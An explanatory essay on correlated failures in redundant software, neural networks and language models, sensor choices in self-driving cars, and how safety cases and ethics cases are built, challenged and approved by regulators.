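Engineers once hoped to get independent failures from conventional software by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. This method, called N-version programming, dates from 1978. Its best-known test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to examine simulated radar echoes and determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

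Each of the students' programs had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Knight and Leveson checked the results against those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time.

If the programs had failed independently, these rates imply that two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This actually happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. Some pairs failed together far more often than others. In each of these examples, the first program came from Virginia and the second from Irvine.

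| Pair of programs | Failures of each | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |
| 3 and 24 | 2,297 and 260 | 0.6 | 0 |

Program 20 failed on every input that program 8 failed on, so it would have been useless as a backup for program 8. Programs 6 and 22 failed almost independently of each other. The students all worked in much the same way, so nobody could have known from their methods which programs would fail together.

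Separately written programs may fail on the same inputs because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, their answers were surprisingly similar. One task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer allowed for only one of these cases. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first failed every time the second did. Another possibility is that compilers and testing remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

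The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. However, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to other problems. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the multiplication suggests, not that it never works. In a later analysis of the same programs, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that minor differences in how programmers work would probably do little to prevent these shared failures.

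Hardware has the same problem. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

### Do separately trained networks fail together?

The simplest way to get a second neural network is to train the same design again on the same data, starting from different random numbers. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 60,000 such training runs, in which 36.2% of the resulting networks classified one test image correctly and 60.7% were right about another. Two networks picked at random would both get the harder image wrong about 41% of the time, so a second copy is not much of a safeguard for an image like that.

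Changing the design may not help enough either. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that two neural networks made strongly correlated errors on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

Researchers have measured the effect in most detail in language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77, while those between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. If the models' errors are about equally large, averaging the three forecasts would reduce the error variance by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

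More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). A developer who picks the two most accurate models for a redundant pair may therefore get two that fail together. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. Its results suggest that the main cause is not that models find the same questions hard, because the models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. Overlapping training data may be part of the explanation.

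These figures do not apply directly to cars, because forecasting errors vary in size while a detector either finds a pedestrian or misses her, and because two language models have more in common than a camera and a radar do. But in the two-channel example, a correlation of only 0.01 made the joint failure rate a hundred times higher, and even the human forecasters' correlation of 0.1 would make it about a thousand times higher.

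The results matter more directly for AI-written software. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with many versions again now that a program costs so little to produce. If one model writes all the versions, they may well share misconceptions, as the students' programs did.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone. Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar.

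Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that extra sensors make a car less safe. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in a post quoted by Teslarati. He said Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety. He also claimed that disagreement between sensors was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo was already testing them there. Waymo later carried passengers on freeways, but stopped because its cars had trouble with closed lanes. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy says the cameras already capture enough information and the difficulty is extracting it, according to New India Abroad.

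Cameras are also cheaper than lidar, and Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* predicts that Tesla's robotaxi will cost a fraction of what Waymo's does if the approach works. The saving may be shrinking, since Waymo (2026) reports that lidar has become much cheaper over the past five years. The British test requires risk to be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable, so if lidar prevents deaths, each fall in its price makes leaving it out harder to justify.

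When two sensors disagree about whether something is in the way, the car can slow down, which is a reasonable answer to Musk's question. Swedish railways used this principle in the Gothenburg area, where two separately written programs controlled the signals. If their results differed, the signals turned red. The drawback is more false alarms. If each of two sensors raises a false alarm in one encounter in 1,000 and the car brakes for either, it will brake needlessly almost twice as often as with one. A developer could avoid this by braking only when both sensors agree, but then a miss by either one is enough to cause a crash. If each sensor misses one obstacle in 10,000, the car would miss nearly two in 10,000, almost twice as many as with one sensor. So Musk is right that a second sensor can increase risk if engineers combine the two badly.

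Uber's crash in Tempe is a partial example. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and Bloomfield and Rushby blame the software's changing classifications of Elaine Herzberg on a particularly poor method of combining these sensors. But only the first change, from "vehicle" to "other", came from switching from radar to lidar. All the later ones came from the lidar's classifier, so removing the other sensors would not have prevented them.

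Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a better method, in which software keeps a single model of the scene, predicts what each sensor should detect next and treats a large mismatch as a warning. If a car ahead disappears from view, for example, the software could infer that something undetected, such as a white lorry against pale clouds, is hiding it, and change lanes as a precaution. They think the method would justify only modest confidence.

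Waymo's case for several sensors is that they fail in different conditions. Its head of onboard software described lidar and radar to Fortune (2025) as "an additional safety net". Evidence from Tesla's cars supports the concern about cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. The software either did not detect that the cameras' view was poor or warned the driver only moments before the crash. According to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it in many of the crashes NHTSA reviewed. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine.

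Full Self-Driving requires a driver to supervise it, so these cars did have a second channel. But the driver is a less useful backup when glare or dust impairs the cameras, because those conditions also make it harder for a person to see, and someone whose car has given no warning may not be looking for danger.

Radar might have detected some of the vehicles that the cameras missed, but the nine crashes alone are not enough to tell how many it would have prevented. That requires comparing crash rates for similar Teslas with and without radar in the same conditions. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage and any tests in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 change. It also asked for the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Despite the suggestive title, the document's conclusions are not given in the letter.

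Waymo's low crash rate does not prove that extra sensors make cars safer, because its cars also differ from Tesla's in their maps, their software and where they drive. Extra sensors also do not help with mistakes that happen after sensing. Waymo's car in San Antonio detected the flood but drove into it. Cruise's cars also combined cameras, radar and lidar, yet one lost track of the woman it then dragged. The published evidence gives good reason to want a sensor that works in glare and dust, but it does not show how many crashes such a sensor would prevent.

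### What a developer can measure

A developer can estimate how often a second channel fails when the first one does. If lidar has detected the obstacle in all of 300 camera misses, the developer can be 95% confident that lidar fails in no more than about 1% of camera misses. If the camera misses one obstacle in 10,000, collecting 300 misses takes about three million encounters, which a large fleet could manage. If the two channels in the example were independent, lidar would miss only one in 10,000 of the obstacles the camera misses. Showing that it misses no more than that would take about 30,000 camera misses, or 300 million encounters. Testing the whole system for a joint failure rate of one in 100 million would take the same number, so dividing it into two channels does not reduce the testing needed.

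In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, given the reliability that life-critical systems need. They found the other arguments for this assumption too weak to justify it either.

Joint misses are also the hardest to find. When a camera misses a pedestrian and lidar detects her, the disagreement appears in the car's records, but when both miss her, the records show an empty road. Knight and Leveson similarly criticised earlier experiments because the researchers had assumed that two programs were right whenever they agreed. In their own experiment, they could check the results against the 28th program. To find joint misses, a car company would need people to review a sample of the recordings, or another sensor that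 fails for different reasons.

Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than those without, and they cite evidence that combined perception systems outperform their individual components. They also think a developer can validate modest confidence in independence. With the 300 camera misses, for instance, a company could claim that its car overlooks about one obstacle in a million. That rate is a hundred times better than the camera's alone, but a hundred times worse than the rate the company would get by assuming independence.

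## Safety cases, ethics cases and who must accept them

A developer may have test results for its car's perception, a proof about its planner, a monitor, and an estimate of how often the camera and lidar miss the same obstacle. It still has to show from these that the car as a whole is acceptably safe. A safety case sets out that reasoning so that other people can check it, and its value depends partly on who checks it.

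### A safety case for one crossing

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement, such as "the car yields at crossings". Evidence, such as a test report, establishes the relevant facts. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. A safety case also relies on assumptions that it doesn't prove. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s.

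Suppose a developer wants to show that its car yields to pedestrians at marked crossings in daylight, on dry roads, at up to 15 metres a second. The top claim is that the car fails to yield in at most one of every 100,000 encounters with a pedestrian who is crossing or about to cross. Three smaller claims support it.

1. Perception finds the pedestrian by the time the car is 50 metres away, except in at most one encounter in 1,000. The evidence is 3,000 test encounters without a miss, none of them from the training data.
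2. Once perception has found her, the car stops before the crossing. The evidence is a proof that the car needs 26.25 metres to stop.
3. If perception misses her, a separate lidar monitor stops the car in at least 99 of 100 cases. The evidence is 300 recorded misses, in all of which the monitor would have braked in time.

The developer argues that the car fails to yield only when perception and the monitor both miss the pedestrian, which happens at most once in 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 encounters. The developer assumes that the brakes work and that test conditions resemble those on the streets.

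The main remaining doubt concerns people unlike those in the tests. Perception and the monitor might both miss a wheelchair user partly hidden by a parked car more often than estimated. The proof doesn't reduce this doubt, because it assumes that perception has already detected the pedestrian.

Writing the case out also makes it easier to see that the top claim is too weak, and that a regulator could accept every step of the argument and still refuse to approve the car. If a fleet makes 500,000 trips a week, as Waymo's does, and each trip includes one such encounter, the cars could fail to yield five times a week without contradicting the claim.

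### Six stages for a learned component

The first claim is the hardest to support because it concerns a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives a six-stage method for building this part of a safety case. The table applies the method to the crossing, mostly using examples from the guidance.

| Stage | What developers do | Example |
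|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the car's safety requirements the component must meet | Identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable performance and robustness | Place each person within 5 pixels, whatever their pose |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect the data | Images in sunlight, cloud and street lighting |
| 4. Learning | Train the network and test it during development | Try the network on an internal test set |
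| 5. Verification | Check it independently, with fresh data or proofs | Add images that combine fog with low light |
| 6. Deployment | Install it, test it again and monitor the assumptions | Detect when the light is too poor for the detector |

Much can go wrong in the second stage. One example requirement is that the detector recognise whether a person is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. If half the test images show a person and all the errors are misses, a detector could meet this requirement and still miss 14% of people. For this sort of reason, Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on any single measure.

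In the third stage, developers decide what counts as a correct label. A pedestrian covers many pixels, so they might record her position as the part of her body nearest the road. The choice of labels can also change how accurate a network appears. In a study of eye disease that Hawkins and colleagues cite, three specialists first labelled images by majority vote and later by settling their disagreements. With the second set of labels, the same model made 30% fewer errors.

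For the fifth stage, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) suggests verifying a detector against a mathematical model of fog. Engineers find the fog density at which the detector stops meeting its requirement and compare it with the thickest fog they expect. The result means more to a safety engineer than a proof about tiny changes to pixels, provided the model resembles real fog.

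The last stage includes designing the car to tolerate the detector's mistakes. Hawkins and colleagues describe a detector that is right in 80% of video frames, in a car that uses the majority result from several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But consecutive frames look much alike, so the real gain may be far smaller.

### The whole system

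The six stages start from requirements set by somebody else, and the method assumes that these are correct. If the car were allowed to drive at 20 metres a second on wet roads, it would need about 77 metres to stop, so a detector that met its 50-metre requirement would still find pedestrians too late.

SACE, the whole-system method that McDermid and colleagues describe, is meant to catch that mistake. Its first four phases cover the operating context, the hazardous scenarios, a concept of how the system will stay safe, and the safety requirements. The fifth phase, design, uses AMLAS if the design includes a learned component. The remaining phases deal with hazardous failures, operation outside the intended conditions, and verification of the whole system.

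People have applied AMLAS to several systems, including the sepsis adviser AI Clinician and an emergency braking system for pedestrians. During deployment of another, an AI that helps diagnose prostate cancer, people found a hazard they had missed during design. The AI could correctly classify a case as cancer but mark too little of the tissue, according to Paterson and colleagues. The discovery led to a review of the original hazard analysis.

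McDermid and colleagues admit that their approach is not precise about how much evidence a safety case needs. Two developers could follow every stage, one testing 300 encounters and the other 30,000, and somebody would still have to judge whether each had tested enough.

Keeping a case up to date is also hard. If the developer retrains the pedestrian detector, the first and third claims in the crossing example need new evidence, although the proof still holds. Lee and colleagues point out that some applications depend on another company's model, whose updates the application's owner does not control.

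Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, consider the new hazards of cars that follow spoken or written instructions. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse when somebody is behind it, so the developer must show that the car rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. They built a safety case for a research system called SimLingo, but the top claim applies only inside a driving simulator.

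### From safety to ethics

A car can be safe enough on average and still be unfair to the people who bear its risks. In *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2023) extend the safety case to cover ethical objections like this. Their top claim is that using the system for its intended purpose, in its intended setting, will be ethically acceptable, which they define as meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it.

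Four principles supply the main supporting claims, which Porter and colleagues illustrate with a robotaxi service in a city centre.

The first claim is that the service benefits particular groups. For instance, passengers may travel more easily and residents may breathe cleaner air. The developer needs evidence of how likely each benefit is and how much it matters to the people concerned, and must keep checking that they receive it. If the developer forecasts cleaner air, it would need to measure air quality once the cars are running.

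The second claim is that the service causes no unjustified harm. Harm includes crashes, for which an ordinary safety case provides much of the evidence, as well as anxiety, lost privacy and lost work.

A third claim concerns human autonomy, people's capacity to live by their own reasons. The service must not manipulate or deceive people, and they should be able to stop or avoid a car that malfunctions. The car should also respond to reasons they would endorse. For example, a woman riding alone at night might not want it to pick up a drunken stag party. People should be able to consent or opt out, but where this is not feasible, Porter and colleagues think a trustworthy regulator may consent for them. This is a large concession because it would apply to most pedestrians.

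The last of the four is justice. The developer lists the benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy for every group, then compares the groups. No group may bear only risk, so taxi drivers who may lose their work must receive some benefit or meaningful compensation, such as retraining. The developer must also check that the service does not entrench existing inequalities, for instance by being unusable for disabled passengers.

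Transparency supports all these claims. People need enough true, relevant and understandable information about the car's behaviour and the decisions behind its design.

Representatives of the affected groups then discuss any remaining trade-offs with a multidisciplinary team. As in the design discussions that Burton and colleagues suggested, they revise their judgements and principles until these are consistent, a method known as reflective equilibrium. In the robotaxi example, residents might accept the service on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if the air gets worse.

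### Can an argument settle a moral disagreement?

Suppose blind residents want the cars to stop whenever anybody stands at a kerb near a crossing. Bus passengers object because the stops would hold up their buses. Studies show that the cautious rule would prevent one injury a year and add 10 seconds to each of 200,000 bus journeys, or about 556 hours in total. The two groups may accept these findings and still disagree about whether preventing the injury is worth the delay.

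Discussion can still help. The groups may discover that moving a bus stop would remove most of the delay. Porter and colleagues expect developers to consider changing the surroundings as well as the car. Some moral disagreements also turn out to be about facts. If the bus passengers had feared a delay of two minutes, learning that the measured delay is shorter might satisfy them.

When neither happens, the definition of acceptability may give no answer, because each group could reasonably reject the rule the other prefers. The definition also covers only objections to deployment. If the cars would prevent deaths, the people they would save could reasonably object to keeping them off the road. An ethics case limited to objections to deployment therefore favours leaving things as they are.

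Porter and colleagues worry that powerful companies could dominate the discussion. To keep it fair, they recommend that vulnerable groups be well represented and that an independent person, such as an ethicist, take part. They also acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure many of the harms and benefits, or how far along the supply chain to look for affected people.

An ethics case can expose a moral disagreement and sometimes narrow it. If a disagreement remains, someone with authority has to decide, and those who are overruled can at least see the basis for the decision in the ethics case.

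### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

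Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, much as Clifford's shipowner trusted his ship's earlier voyages. They had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, yet gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ, the project's independent adviser, failed to stop this. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their authors would concentrate on danger.

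Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticized safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She warned that people whose task is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. She also complained that most writing on safety cases explains how to prepare them but doesn't test whether they work.

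There is still little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. For a 2017 NASA report, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners about their claimed benefits. Such a study can show why engineers value safety cases, but not how many accidents they prevent.

A before-and-after comparison would also be hard to interpret. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, but responsibility for offshore safety passed to a different regulator at about the same time, so either change could have caused any later fall in accidents. Evaluations of AMLAS are at an early stage, and Paterson and colleagues expect their own case studies to give qualitative results. The argument for requiring safety cases therefore rests mainly on the good reasons for wanting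 explicit arguments and on experience of particular systems.

### Looking for reasons to doubt the case

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern and try to counter it at every step. They ask the people writing a case to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case, and to record how they dealt with each one.

An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to support a claim. The crossing example has one, because the proof covers only what the car does once its software has decided to yield. A car cannot stop for everyone standing near a kerb, so the software must first predict whether the pedestrian will cross, and the proof does not cover that prediction. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a recording of the car detecting a pedestrian and driving on as she stepped out.

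The missing step could make the top claim false. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000 the software wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will wait, and she steps out too late for the monitor to stop the car. The car then fails to yield in about 11 of every 100,000 encounters, 11 times the rate in the top claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby want to catch such gaps by making arguments deductive, so that the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one. In the crossing example, this would require an extra claim that a double miss is the only way the car can fail to yield. Anyone trying to support that claim would soon find that a wrong prediction can also make the car fail to yield.

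They also ask whether evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. If e is the evidence and c the claim, one measure of its strength is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where P(e | c) is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true. Suppose a detector has a 95% chance of doing well on the developer's usual test images if it is good enough for the road, and an 80% chance if it is not. The measure is then 0.15 / 1.75, or about 0.09, so a good score is weak evidence. If a harder test gave 90% and 10%, the measure would be 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby do not expect engineers to know such probabilities exactly, and think rough judgements are usually enough.

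A long case can be weak even if every part looks strong. If it depends on 20 independent claims, 95% confidence in each gives only 0.95^20, or about 36%, confidence that all 20 are true. Reaching 90% confidence overall would require about 99.5% confidence in each claim. More elaborate calculations may not help. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods of quantifying confidence in these arguments and found that all could give implausible results.

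The most direct answer to Leveson is a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the system is not safe. The team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. A countercase might have helped with the Nimrod, where many hazards remained open, but QinetiQ's failure shows that a separate organisation does not guarantee a serious challenge. The team needs time, access to the evidence and no reason to please the developer. The rationale is sensible, but Bloomfield and Rushby presented countercases as an idea still to be evaluated, so the method has no record yet of preventing accidents.

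### Who has to be convinced

A developer's managers can challenge a safety case, but they also want to release the product. Laws differ on whether anyone else must accept the case before release.

| Regime | Who decides before use | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American cars | The manufacturer, though some states require permits | In force |
| UN regulation on automated driving | A national approval authority | Adopted, expected in force in January 2027 |
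| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Ministers | Full regulations planned for late 2027 |
| European aviation | The EU's aviation safety agency or a national authority | In force, with specifications for AI proposed in November 2025 |

Under American federal law, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the safety standards. NHTSA does not approve a model before sale, but it can investigate and order recalls afterwards. The standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags, so they give little guidance on how well software must drive. Waymo prepares a safety case before a release, but under the federal system Waymo itself decides whether the case is good enough. This avoids the delay that worried Kalra and Groves, but the federal regulator may not examine a weakness, such as cars driving past school buses, until it has appeared on the road.

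The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, and chose outside approval for most of its members. Manufacturers must submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. They must also report serious events once the cars are in use and let auditors examine how they manage safety. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). But Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules set no single performance figure for all cars.

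The forum adopted identical rules under two agreements. One version, numbered 185 in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), falls under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties. A car made in one of these countries can be sold in the others without further checks, according to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. WAM expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but an official of the UN working party behind them said January 2027.

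Mutual recognition spares companies from proving the same thing many times, but it also makes the most lenient authority important. According to a co-chair of the drafting group, quoted by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Two authorities could therefore read the same case and reach different verdicts. The forum's experts have been drafting common guidance on evidence to reduce this risk, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes.

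The United States, Canada and China voted for the other version, under a 1998 agreement that does not provide for mutual recognition. Each country must put the rules through its own legislative or regulatory process, so the American vote did not by itself oblige American companies to submit safety cases.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers will authorise a vehicle if they are satisfied that it can drive itself safely and legally. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that applicants submit a safety case. The Act requires ministers to consult organisations representing road users before setting the safety principles, so pedestrians have an indirect say in the standard, though not in the decision on a particular car.

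European aviation rules require more scrutiny where the danger is greater. A new airliner needs a type certificate from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency before it carries passengers. Small drones in the lowest-risk category need no prior authorisation, but operators of riskier flights usually have to submit a risk assessment to a national authority. Spraying a burning building from a drone would probably count as a riskier flight.

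Outside approval is useful only to the extent that the approver can check the case. The US Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. An authority without engineers who understand machine learning may likewise have to trust the developer's account. Even so, requiring a company to convince someone who gains nothing from the system's release is a sensible response to confirmation bias, especially when the people at risk cannot examine the case themselves.

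### Internal review of autonomous weapons

Secrecy makes outside approval of weapons harder. The US Department of Defense instead reviews autonomous weapons internally under Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack.

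Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The reviewers include under secretaries of the department and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, they must be satisfied that the weapon has performed as intended in realistic tests and that the chance and consequences of failure are low enough. Lawyers must also review the weapon. Some systems are exempt from the senior review, including certain supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against attack. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

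These reviewers can examine secret evidence and, unlike many safety engineers in companies, have the power to stop a programme. But they all belong to the department that wants the weapon, and the waiver applies when the pressure to use it is greatest. The department could reduce the risk of bias by giving a separate team full access to the evidence and the task of arguing against fielding. Civilians near a future target would still have no part in the decision, although their reasonable objections would count under Porter and colleagues' definition.
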